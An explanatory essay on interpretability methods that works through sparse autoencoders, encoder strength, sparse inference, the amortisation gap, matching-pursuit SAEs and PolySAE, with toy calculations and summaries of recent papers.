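# Which parts of an interpretability method must be legible and which only accurate

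## The parts of an interpretability method

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. Engineers choose how a language model learns, but nobody specifies what the finished model computes, and the numbers inside it have no labels. Most methods for turning those numbers into something a person can use have similar parts. The first part reads the model's internal state. The second is an intermediate description of that state, called the code. The third turns the code back into numbers or into a prediction, and the fourth is an explanation, in words, of what the code means. A person has to understand some of these parts, while others may only have to give the right output.

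### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position it holds a list of numbers, often thousands long, called the activation. In some layers each number is the output of one neuron. Researchers can sometimes interpret these neurons one at a time, because some stand for a single thing, but others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text.

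The usual explanation for why a single neuron responds to several features is superposition, meaning that the network stores more features than its activation has dimensions. Each feature has a direction in the space of possible activations, and when the feature is present, the activation moves some distance along that direction. When several features are present, the movements add up. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) shows this in an image network, where the representation of an elephant plus that of a pink ball is close to the representation of a picture containing both. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so when features outnumber dimensions, some of their directions must overlap, and a single neuron responds to several of them.

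*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two features stored in one number. The first feature adds 1 and the second subtracts 1. Reading positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second fails only when both are present and cancel to zero. If each feature appears independently in 5% of inputs, that happens in one input in 400. A linear reader, which only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, can never recover more than half of the variation in either feature, however rare they are. So superposition works when features are sparse (seldom present together) and the reader has some nonlinearity, such as a cut-off at zero.

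*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model's average prediction loss is about 0.8. If it fires for two unrelated features, the loss falls to about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though the model has no overlapping directions. Methods that look for directions can also find readable ones where there is no superposition, so their success does not prove it either.

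### A sparse autoencoder, step by step

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions, and looked most closely at one with 4,096. The encoder turns an activation x into a code f(x):

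f(x) = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

It subtracts a fixed offset b_d and multiplies the result by a matrix W_e, which has one row of weights per feature and so gives one score per feature. It then adds a bias b_e, which works as a threshold when it is negative. ReLU replaces every negative score with zero. What remains is the code, one number for each feature and most of them zero. The decoder builds an approximation x′ of the original activation:

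x′ = W_d f(x) + b_d

The columns of W_d are the dictionary. The decoder takes each active feature's direction in the amount given by the code, adds these together and puts the offset back. Training adjusts all the weights to make a loss small:

loss = |x − x′|² + λ × (sum of the numbers in f(x))

The squared error pushes towards good reconstruction, and the penalty, weighted by λ, pushes towards few active features. Penalizing the number of active features would be more direct, but as Barez and colleagues explain, that count has zero slope almost everywhere, so it can't guide training. They also explain that designers usually fix each dictionary direction at length 1 because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the code and lengthening the directions to match, without becoming any sparser.

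In a toy example, each activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The offset is (1, 1), the encoder's rows are the same three directions, every bias is −0.5, and λ is 0.1. The first number in an activation is ambiguous because it rises with the first feature and falls with the third.

For the activation (3, 1.2), subtracting the offset leaves (2, 0.2). The three scores are 2, 0.2 and −1.36, and adding the biases gives 1.5, −0.3 and −1.86. ReLU turns these into the code (1.5, 0, 0). The decoder multiplies (1, 0) by 1.5 and adds the offset, giving (2.5, 1). This differs from the activation by (0.5, 0.2), a squared error of 0.29. The penalty adds 0.15, for a loss of 0.44.

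The missing (0.5, 0.2) is the reconstruction error, and any information the model stored there is absent from the code. Searching for the best code for this input with the same dictionary would give (1.95, 0.15, 0), with a loss of about 0.22. The distance between the encoder's code and the best one is the amortisation gap, which *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tries to narrow with an encoder that takes several steps.

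A label is a short verbal description of a feature, and it is the first part of the method that involves words. The feature itself is a column of numbers, so somebody has to look at the texts on which it is most active and write the label. One feature that Bricken and colleagues studied was active mainly on Arabic script. Such text made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. "Arabic script" is a good label on that evidence, but it played no part in the training. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the loss would be the same if the directions meant nothing to anyone.

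### Legible, accurate, faithful

A part of a method is legible when a person can follow how it produces its output and say what it does. It is accurate when it gives the right output by some stated measure, whether or not anyone can follow how. The decoder of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is very legible, because raising a feature's activation by one unit adds that feature's direction to the output, whatever other features are active.

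Part of an interpretability method can be legible without being accurate, and the reverse is also possible. A newer method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), shows both cases. It uses one language model to turn an activation into a passage of text and a second to turn the text back into an activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example in which the text is easy to read but wrong, because it quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a prompt that contains no such phrase. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained NLAs whose second model recovers 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations from the text alone, but no person can trace how that model's weights turn a few sentences into a list of numbers.

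An explanation is faithful when its claims about what the model's internal states do are true. Whether a claim is true depends on exactly what it claims, and the literature is inconsistent about this. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines explanations that pick out the important words in an input. One accepted test checks whether the model's prediction stays the same when only those words are kept, and another checks whether it changes when they are deleted. Suppose a hostile film review contains both "awful" and "dreadful". "Awful" alone may be enough to produce a negative prediction, yet deleting it may change nothing, because "dreadful" is still there. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these tests, and a third based on predicted changes in the output, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite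 orders. They argue that this happens because each test checks a different claim. For methods that work on internal states, it is probably best to state the claim before choosing the test.

### Two kinds of check

Researchers mostly check these methods by reconstruction or by intervention.

Reconstruction measures how well the decoder rebuilds the activation from the code. The usual metric is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus error divided by variance. The error is the average squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction, and the variance is the average squared distance between an activation and the mean activation. If the toy SAE's error were 0.29 and the variance were 2.9, the score would be 1 − 0.29/2.9, or 0.9. A decoder that always returned the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. A stricter check replaces the original activation with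 the rebuilt one as the model runs and measures how much worse the model's predictions get.

A high reconstruction score shows that the code holds enough information to recover most of the activation, but not that the code's units are the ones the model uses. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, so they knew the true directions. Two common SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance, but their dictionaries came close to only 3 of the 3,200 directions. Another design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the directions in the same setting. In a real model, however, nobody has a list of the true directions to check against.

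Variance is also a poor guide to what matters for behaviour. Braun and colleagues found that an ordinary SAE had 593 features in the neighbourhood of one high-variance direction, yet scrambling the activation along that direction barely changed the model's output, except at the first token (also reported by Shi and colleagues). Components with little variance can also have a large effect. Gurnee and colleagues split the representations of concepts into a small component, typically 6 to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the small component for that of another concept put the other concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

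An intervention changes an internal state of the model to test whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. Bricken and colleagues set their Arabic-script feature to zero and found that the model got worse at predicting Arabic script. They also pinned the feature at its highest observed value while the model continued a plain list of numbers, and the effect again matched the label. The SAE was trained only on activations, not on the model's output, so the label could have failed these tests. Šekrst and Geld use as their standard an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the experimenters replaced an internal feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

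This is stronger evidence because it bears on what the state does, but the description of the state can still be wrong. Šekrst and Geld argue that if a state changes a model's behaviour in tests, "the model believes it is being tested" and "the prompt looks artificial" may predict the same result, in which case the experiment does not show which description is right. A successful intervention also does not show that the model represents the property only in that feature, a point Barez and colleagues make about directions that switch a model's refusals on and off.

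Weak methods can also score well on some intervention tests. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with some parts frozen at random starting values, or with the dictionary kept close to its random starting values. On a benchmark of causal edits, these SAEs scored 0.73 and fully trained ones scored 0.72. A more demanding test, which measures whether a few edits can reproduce a specific change in the model's behaviour, did distinguish SAEs with a frozen dictionary from fully trained ones. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. The fourth requires that the activation can be replaced harmlessly, the fifth that interventions succeed, and the sixth that the explanation predicts results not used to fit it.

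### Where the nonlinearity lies

Other methods divide the same work differently among their parts. A linear step is easy to follow because each input contributes to the result separately. In a nonlinear step, the effect of one input can depend on all the others, so it matters which part of the method contains that step.

| Method | What it does | Where the nonlinearity lies |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | Rebuilds an activation from a sparse code | In the encoder's threshold; the decoder is linear |
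| Transcoder | Predicts a layer's output from its input through a sparse code | In the encoder's threshold, which stands in for the layer's own nonlinearity |
| Crosscoder | Rebuilds activations from several layers or several models through one sparse code | In the threshold on the shared code; the decoders are linear |
| Linear probe | Reads one chosen property from an activation | Nowhere before the final step that turns a score into a probability or a yes or no |
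| Attribution graph | Maps which features contributed to which others, and to the answer, on one prompt | In the features' thresholds; the links are linear because the method holds the model's attention pattern and rescaling fixed |
| NLA | Turns an activation into text and the text back into an activation | Throughout both language models |

Suppose an auditor reports that an activation contains 1.5 units of the direction for Arabic script. This claim is about the code, the dictionary and the label. Whether the 1.5 came from a one-pass encoder, a slow search or a huge network that nobody can read seems not to matter, as long as the sum is right. But if the auditor says that the model's own layer detects Arabic script by weighing certain inputs against a threshold, and offers a transcoder's encoder as evidence, then the encoder is part of the claim and someone has to be able to read it.

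A part may need to be legible only when the claim is about that part. If so, designers could make every other part as complex as accuracy requires. The danger is that a part nobody reads will introduce something false into a part that people do read. Bricken and colleagues had a similar worry when they chose their encoder. They decided against stronger search methods partly because such methods might recover, from an activation, features that the model itself cannot use.

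## How strong the encoder may be

### Finding the few directions

Once training has settled the dictionary, the encoder has to find which few directions add up to a given activation, and how much of each. This task is called sparse inference. When a dictionary has more directions than the activation has dimensions, some combinations of directions cancel to zero, and adding any multiple of such a combination to a code leaves the rebuilt activation unchanged. Infinitely many codes can therefore rebuild the same activation perfectly, and the encoder can choose among them only by requiring the code to be sparse.

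The surest way to find the sparse combination is to try every small set of directions. A dictionary of 16,384 directions has about 134 million pairs, which a computer could check, but far too many sets of 30. Bricken and colleagues note that the exact problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly, so practical searches use shortcuts.

Matching pursuit picks one direction at a time. It takes the dot product of each direction with the activation (the sum of the products of matching entries), picks the direction with the largest dot product, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats this on what is left, the residual. In the previous section's toy SAE, subtracting the offset left (2, 0.2). The direction (1, 0) has the largest dot product with this, so matching pursuit puts 2 in the code and leaves a residual of (0, 0.2). The direction (0, 1)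 accounts for the rest. The resulting code, (2, 0.2, 0), leaves no error, whereas the SAE's own encoder gave (1.5, 0, 0).

FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, adjusts all the numbers in the code together. The plain version, ISTA, starts from a code of zeros. On each pass it adds to each number a multiple of the dot product of that number's direction with the residual, subtracts a small fixed amount to keep the code sparse, and sets any negative number to zero. With a suitable step size, the toy code is (0.975, 0.075, 0) after the first pass and (1.4625, 0.1125, 0) after the second, and its distance from the best code, (1.95, 0.15, 0), halves on every pass. FISTA usually needs fewer passes because it carries some of each step's movement into the next.

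Both methods compare the code they have so far with the activation and correct the code, but a one-pass encoder does not. It scores every direction once and applies a threshold, so if two overlapping directions both get a high score because of a single feature, no later step removes the spurious one. It uses very little compute per input because training does the work of the search once, and every later input gets an approximate answer in a single step. This is called amortised inference. Researchers can also combine the two approaches by keeping a trained SAE's dictionary and replacing its encoder with a search for each input's code, which is known as inference-time optimisation.

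### What one pass cannot do

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that the one-pass encoder's shortfall can remain however well it is trained. Suppose that N features share an activation of M dimensions, that K of them (two or more) can be active at once, and that M is smaller than N but large enough for a search to recover every sparse code. Then an encoder made of one linear map followed by a nonlinearity must have a non-zero amortisation gap.

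The proof works by counting dimensions. Suppose the encoder receives N inputs, each with a different single feature active, and its scores before the nonlinearity are put in a table with one row per input and one column per feature. ReLU can only turn negative scores into zeros, so each feature's score on its own input must be right before ReLU is applied, and all the other scores must be zero or negative. When two features are active together, linearity makes the first feature's score the sum of its scores on the two separate inputs. That sum is right only if the first feature's score on the second input is zero. The same holds for every pair, so every score off the diagonal is zero and the table has N independent rows. But the scores are computed linearly from an activation with M dimensions, which allows at most M independent rows. Since M is smaller than N, no such encoder exists.

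A linear encoder can fail even when it only has to detect features, not measure their amounts. Take a four-dimensional activation and five directions, of which at most two are active at once. The first four, d1 to d4, are the axes of the space, and the fifth is d5 = (½, ½, ½, ½). A linear detector for d5 fires when a weighted sum of the activation's entries exceeds a threshold. It should not fire on d1 + d2 = (1, 1, 0, 0) or d3 + d4 = (0, 0, 1, 1), since neither contains d5, so its sum must be no higher than the threshold on either. The average of these two inputs is d5, and because the detector is linear, its sum on d5 is the average of its sums on the two inputs. That average is also no higher than the threshold, so the detector does not fire on d5 either, whatever its weights and threshold.

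Yet the activation determines any code that uses at most two directions. The only way to combine these directions into zero is d1 + d2 + d3 + d4 − 2d5, which uses all five. If two different codes of this kind gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most four directions that equals zero, and there is none. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition that codes of at most k directions are unique if no set of 2k or fewer directions can cancel. A search that tries all ten pairs will find the right code every time, because only a pair containing the true directions leaves no error.

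Searches that use less compute can still go wrong here. When the activation is d1 + d2, matching pursuit finds that d1, d2 and d5 all have a dot product of 1 with it. If it breaks the tie by choosing d5, the residual is (½, ½, −½, −½), and the next steps start correcting the error that choice introduced.

An encoder can also find the amounts without a search. As long as the amounts are positive and at most two directions are active, the amount of d5 is twice the smallest of the four entries, and the amount of each axis is its entry minus that smallest one. For the activation (0.6, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3), this gives 0.6 of d5 and 0.3 of d1. A network can compute the smaller of two numbers a and b as a − ReLU(a − b), so two successive layers of ReLUs are enough to find the smallest of four. The theorem restricts only encoders with a single nonlinear step, so it doesn't rule out a multilayer perceptron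 (MLP), which alternates linear maps and nonlinearities several times and still runs in one pass.

### Written linearly, read nonlinearly

In the example, all five features are linearly represented, because the activation is their weighted sum, but d5 is not linearly accessible, because no linear detector can pick it out. Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that the literature tends to conflate these two properties, taking evidence that models represent concepts as directions to mean that a linear detector can recover them.

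The difference could be large in a real model. For a million concepts with 100 active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. The first figure is 100 × ln(10,000), from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. The second comes from a lower bound by Garg and colleagues that grows roughly with the square of the number of active concepts. Both figures are only rough because they leave out constants that the theory does not determine. A typical language model's activation has 4,096 dimensions, which is between the two estimates.

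Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, thinks this overstates the difficulty. The larger figure is needed to guarantee success for every possible combination of 100 concepts. He proves that, for any one combination with randomly drawn directions, a linear reader succeeds with high probability if the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of active concepts times the logarithm of the total. By a rough calculation on his assumptions, 100 concepts active at strength 1 in 4,096 dimensions produce interference on any one score with a standard deviation of √(100/4,096), or about 0.16. A threshold of 0.75 would miss five or six of the 100 and falsely report about one of the other million.

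That detector is good but idealised. A concept active at strength 0.3 would almost never clear the threshold, and real directions are not random, because related concepts tend to point in similar directions. O'Neill and colleagues describe their theorem as a global, worst-case statement about recovering every code exactly, and say it does not contradict earlier proofs that simple encoders recover most codes from well-behaved distributions. The theorem therefore establishes that a gap exists, but how much the gap matters for a language model is an empirical question. The gap probably matters most for weak features and unusual combinations.

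### Stronger encoders on synthetic data and GPT-2

O'Neill and colleagues first measured the gap on synthetic data, where they knew the true codes. Their standard case had 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 active. When they supplied the true dictionary, an MLP encoder's codes matched the truth nearly 10% better than the SAE's, and inference-time optimisation did best. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, full sparse coding, which searches for codes during training too, beat the SAE by more than 10%. Inference-time optimisation on the SAE's dictionary lost almost all of its advantage.

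They then trained three methods on activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, using 406 million tokens. The methods were an ordinary SAE, a version with a single-hidden-layer MLP as its encoder, and a form of sparse coding that took 100 search steps per batch. Each had a dictionary of 16,896 directions for activations of 768 numbers. The MLP version had slightly lower reconstruction error than the SAE (0.055 against 0.061) and fewer active features per input (31 against 36), but more of its features never fired (22% against 11%).

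For 500 features from each method, GPT-4o wrote a label and a second copy of GPT-4o used the label to predict where the feature would be active. The median F1 score (1 is perfect prediction) was 0.83 for the MLP's features and about 0.6 for both the SAE's and sparse coding's. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that interpretable features do not require simple encoders.

An encoder that nobody can read produced features that were easier to label, so O'Neill and colleagues seem right on this narrow point. The reader of an SAE doesn't need to understand the encoder, because the claim is about the code and the dictionary. But the experiment does not show that stronger encoders are better in general, because sparse coding did the most searching and scored no higher than the SAE. They attribute that mostly to poor tuning of their sparse coding, and say that the MLP's advantage still needs investigating.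 They also used only each feature's strongest activations to write labels, did not test newer SAE designs, and studied only one layer of one small model, which is thin support for a general rule.

### The "too strong" objection

Bricken and colleagues worry that search methods might be "too strong" and find features the model itself cannot use. Even a perfect F1 score would not address this worry, because a label can predict exactly when a feature is active whether or not the model uses that feature. Exact sparse recovery is NP-hard, and Bricken and colleagues consider it certain that a neural network does not do it. An SAE's encoder, however, has almost the same form as one of a language model's own MLP layers, so it should be about as good as the model at extracting features from superposition.

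In the five-direction example, a neuron in the model's next layer cannot isolate d5, because it computes a weighted sum and applies a threshold. A search would identify d5 as active and rebuild the activation perfectly. But if only single neurons ever read this activation, d5 has no separate role in the model, and a safety case that mentioned it would describe something inert.

O'Neill and colleagues reply that the restriction is too tight, because a transformer builds its activations through many rounds of attention and feed-forward computation. This describes how the model writes its activations, but the objection is about how it reads them. A better reply is that an activation in the middle of a deep model still has many nonlinear layers to pass through, and two of them are enough to recover d5. Vompa cites a proof by Liu and colleagues that transformers can carry out a learned version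 of iterative sparse recovery. He infers that language models could pack features more densely than a one-pass SAE can unpack, but grants that nobody knows how far they do.

The strength of the objection therefore depends on the layer. Bricken and colleagues studied a single-layer model, where very little nonlinear computation follows the activations they decomposed, so the worry was well founded there. The objection is weaker for the early and middle layers of a large model. NP-hardness also supports it less than it first appears to, because the hardness concerns the worst case, which no practical encoder solves either. Matching pursuit and FISTA take shortcuts, and a model might take similar ones.

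Intervening on features that only the stronger encoder finds would decide the matter. An experimenter would take inputs where a search finds a feature and the one-pass encoder, using the same dictionary, does not. They would then remove the feature's contribution from the activation and check whether the model's behaviour changes as one would expect from the feature's label.

The overlap between directions complicates this test. Subtracting d5 from an activation also lowers the reading along each of the four axes by a half, so behaviour could change because of d1 even if d5 itself has no effect. A cleaner version would put d5, d1 + d2 and d3 + d4 into the model in turn. Any single threshold neuron that responds to d5 must respond to at least one of the pairs. If the model does something on d5 that it does on neither pair, some later computation distinguishes d5 from the pairs, and the search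 has found a feature the model uses. If what the model does on the pairs can always explain its behaviour on d5, the feature is probably an artefact of the method. O'Neill and colleagues' label scores cannot distinguish these cases, even when the scores are high.

### A better encoder does not rescue a bad dictionary

So far we have assumed that the dictionary is correct. In practice an SAE has to learn it, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues find that most of the damage occurs during this learning. They generated activations from between 50 and 10,000 known concepts and withheld some combinations of concepts from training. A method should cope with a new combination if it has separated the concepts, but not if it has learned to rely on them appearing together.

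FISTA with the true dictionary worked at every size, and a classifier using its codes was about 97% accurate on the new combinations. The SAEs did much worse. Keeping each trained SAE's dictionary but replacing its encoder with FISTA did not meaningfully improve recovery, and starting FISTA from the SAE's own code did not help much either. Many of the learned directions were wrong, and FISTA can only find the best description in terms of the directions it is given.

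Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried learning the dictionary with FISTA, alternating between searching for codes and updating the directions. On a problem with 100 concepts in 47 dimensions, the match between learned and true concepts rose from about 0.5 to about 0.98 (out of 1) with only 1,000 training examples. The SAEs did not reach that level even with more data. But the FISTA method failed with 5,000 concepts, where its learned directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones (1 would mean the same direction). Nobody seems to have a method that learns good dictionaries for very large numbers of concepts, even on artificial data. On Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, text classifiers scored 1.2 percentage points higher on average with the FISTA method's codes than with a standard SAE's.

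This explains why inference-time optimisation gained so little from a learned dictionary in O'Neill and colleagues' experiments. The encoder still matters during training, because an SAE trains its encoder and dictionary together, and each update to the dictionary depends on the encoder's codes. If the encoder confuses two concepts during training, the dictionary may settle on a direction that blends them, and swapping in a better encoder afterwards won't fix the dictionary.

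Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, blame amortised inference for several familiar defects in SAE features. In feature absorption, a general feature stops firing on cases that a more specific feature has taken over, so a feature for animals might not fire on dogs. In feature splitting, one concept breaks up into several features. Other features are dead and never fire, or dense and fire on nearly everything. Increasing sparsity typically made several of these defects worse together. The defects shrank significantly when Sun and colleagues relied less on a shared encoder and more on fitting codes to individual inputs. Because a separate search for every input takes a lot of compute, they propose a compromise that groups features with similar mixed meanings and amortises within each group.

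These results are compatible with those of Barin-Pacela and colleagues if the harm from the encoder occurs during training. If so, the time to use a stronger encoder would be during training. Whether training with one produces a better dictionary is a separate question, which researchers can test with matching pursuit.

### Matching-pursuit SAEs

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built an SAE that uses matching pursuit as its encoder, with no separate encoder weights. At each step, the method chooses the dictionary direction that best matches the residual and subtracts its contribution. Training adjusts the dictionary so that the final residual is small. The decoder is still an ordinary weighted sum, so a person can read the result the same way as any other SAE's.

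After each step, the new residual is perpendicular to the direction just chosen, so the next choice tends to cover something the last one did not. Costa and colleagues argue that this suits hierarchies, where a general concept such as "animal" and a specific one such as "dog" may lie in perpendicular directions while several breeds of dog overlap. On a synthetic tree of concepts, their method preserved both the overlaps within levels and the separation between levels, unlike the other SAEs they tested. The method can also reach features that are not linearly accessible. Each step reads the residual linearly, but the residual depends on which directions were chosen before, so a later step is a nonlinear function of the original activation.

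Vompa's comparison gives some idea of how much this helps on real models. He trained SAEs with 32 active features on an image model, CLIP, and a language model, Qwen3-4B. He also tested his own method, which refines a one-pass TopK code (one that keeps only the highest-scoring features) over several passes. For the language model, he measured how much the prediction loss rose when he replaced the activations with their reconstructions.

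| Encoder | Variance explained, CLIP | Rise in loss, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, one pass | 0.700 | 0.100 |
| Refined TopK, 4 extra passes | 0.751 | 0.098 |
| Refined TopK, 16 extra passes | 0.758 | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 steps | 0.762 | 0.041 |

On Qwen3-4B all four explained about 99.9% of the variance, so the loss column is the more useful comparison. Matching pursuit cut the increase in loss by more than half, while 16 passes of the other method made it worse than no refinement at all. Vompa attributes this to a few very large coefficients that dominate language-model activations. Matching pursuit subtracts those first, which makes the smaller ones easier to detect. The two methods in the bottom rows use the same amount of computation, so the kind of search evidently matters as well as the amount. The loss figure is also modest evidence that a stronger encoder recovers at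 least some information the model uses, because the model's predictions depended on what the extra steps recovered. It does not show that the individual features were the right ones.

An SAE that reconstructs activations more accurately may not recover the model's features better. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations of 768 numbers from 16,384 known features, including hierarchies and correlations. They gave each SAE only 4,096 directions, reasoning that real SAEs also have fewer directions than the model has features. Matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations best but recovered the true features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs, which use a nested training objective, reconstructed the activations less accurately but recovered the features better.

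Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions to change how much the same features overlapped. As the overlap increased, the other SAEs explained less of the variance, as expected for a harder problem, but the matching-pursuit SAEs explained more, even though they recovered the true features less well. The researchers conclude that the method was using accidental overlaps between features to lower its error. This fault differs from the one that worried Bricken and colleagues, because here the encoder reported features that were not in the data.

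The benchmark somewhat disadvantages strong encoders, however. Linear classifiers trained on the true labels detected its most common features almost perfectly, with an average F1 of 0.97, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. Nearly everything there was therefore linearly accessible, so nonlinearity could help an encoder only a little and could hurt it considerably. The five-direction example lies at the other extreme. It is unclear where language models fall between the two, but the available results look more like the benchmark's. Chanin had earlier trained matching-pursuit SAEs with about 32,000 features on Gemma-2-2B, in *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that these SAEs also had excellent reconstruction but low scores on a standard set of feature-quality tests. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) adds that matching pursuit has not reduced feature absorption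 in language models, and that it needs one serial encoder pass for each active feature.

Reconstruction error is a bad guide to how strong an encoder should be. A more flexible encoder can nearly always lower the error, either by finding true features that one pass would miss or by describing the activation with features that are not there, and we cannot tell from the error which it has done.

### Simple encoders make assumptions too

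Even a one-pass encoder builds in assumptions about how concepts are arranged. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) shows that the nonlinearity alone determines which concepts an SAE can detect. With ReLU, a feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so the SAE can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates it from everything else. TopK keeps only the largest activations, so each feature is active in a wedge-shaped region, which assumes that concepts differ by angle. TopK also fixes the number of active features, although some concepts need more directions than others.

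In a test with clusters of points in two dimensions, ReLU encoders had low F1 scores on a cluster that no flat boundary could separate. Hindupur and colleagues designed an encoder that handled this cluster well by measuring the distance from the activation to a set of learned reference points. It still runs in one pass, but it changes the shape of the region in which a feature fires. A user who sees only the finished list of features cannot tell which concepts other shapes would have revealed.

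An encoder can also gain power by looking at more of the input. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to image models, which hold one activation for each patch of the picture. An ordinary SAE encodes each patch separately, so its feature for a staircase may miss patches in the middle of the staircase. The paper's SAE estimates part of each patch's code from the neighbouring patches and is trained to make neighbouring codes agree. It recovered the true concepts better in 288 of 300 settings on synthetic data. On DINOv2, a real image model, its features covered whole regions and matched human concepts more closely, but it reconstructed fine detail less well.

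This encoder reconstructs worse but finds better features, the reverse of matching pursuit. It also changes what the code means, because when it marks a patch as "staircase", some of the evidence may come from a neighbouring patch. The label may well be true of the picture, but showing that it describes what that one activation contains takes a separate check, such as removing the direction from that patch alone and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes.

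## What a linear decoder makes readable

### Fixed contributions

Removing a direction from an activation is a simple operation because an SAE's decoder only adds. Suppose that two features are active, the first at 2 and the second at 3, and that their dictionary directions are d1 and d2. Leaving aside the fixed offset, the decoder's output is

2·d1 + 3·d2

The first feature contributes 2·d1 regardless of the second feature's value. Subtracting 2·d1 removes the first feature, and adding d1 raises it by one unit. Researchers use this to steer models by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activation while the model runs. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, found a feature in the Chinese model Qwen3-8B that they labelled "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party. Steering with it let them switch the model's censorship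 of sensitive topics on and off.

Now suppose the decoder also multiplies the two numbers in the code and adds that amount of a third direction, d12:

2·d1 + 3·d2 + 6·d12

With the second feature at 3, raising the first from 2 to 3 raises their product from 6 to 9, so the output changes by d1 + 3·d12. The effect of this step now depends on the second feature. The change would be d1 if the second feature were at 0, and d1 + 10·d12 if it were at 10. The output also no longer splits into a separate contribution from each feature, because removing the first takes away 2·d1 + 6·d12 and removing the second takes away 3·d2 + 6·d12, which counts the 6·d12 twice.

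With a linear decoder, a reader can work out from the dictionary what a feature adds to the activation. The layers that follow are nonlinear, so adding the same decoder vector may change the model's answer in one context but not in another. The reader therefore needs an intervention to find out how the feature affects behaviour.

### PolySAE

Some designers accept product terms because meanings don't always add. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou et al., 2026) gives the example of "Starbucks", which means more than "star" plus "coffee". A linear decoder can represent Starbucks with its own feature, which hides its parts, or with the features for "star" and "coffee", which makes it look the same as a text that merely mentions both.

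PolySAE keeps the usual encoder, which projects the activation onto one direction per feature and applies a threshold, because Koromilas and colleagues want each feature to stand for a direction in the activation. The decoder adds two terms to the usual sum, one for pairs of features and one for triples. Giving every pair of 16,384 features its own direction would take about 100 billion numbers even for GPT-2 Small, so PolySAE instead gives each feature a short list of numbers, typically 64. It multiplies each list by how active its feature is, adds the lists together, squares each of the 64 totals, and maps the squares back to an activation. If a and b are the activities of two features, squaring a total such as 2a + 3b gives 4a² + 12ab + 9b², and the middle term contains their product. Cubing the totals gives the triples in the same way. The two extra terms add only about 3% to the size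 of the SAE. Because of squares such as 4a² and 9b², even a feature active on its own no longer contributes in proportion to its activity.

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with ordinary SAEs on four language models, using three rules for choosing the active features. Reconstruction was similar, although slightly worse in seven of the 12 comparisons. The main gain was in classification. For each of six sets of labelled texts, they picked the feature whose activity differed most between classes and trained a classifier on that feature alone. The average F1 score rose by about 8 percentage points, but by only 3 on Gemma-2-2B, the largest of the four models. They also reported how much each score rose when the classifier could use five features. Adding those gains to the one-feature scores gives these results for the TopK versions:

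| Model | SAE, one feature | PolySAE, one feature | SAE, five features | PolySAE, five features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 67.1 | 77.9 | 82.3 | 84.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 71.2 | 77.0 | 81.4 | 86.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 75.9 | 81.9 | 86.1 | 88.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 67.7 | 68.4 | 84.6 | 77.6 |

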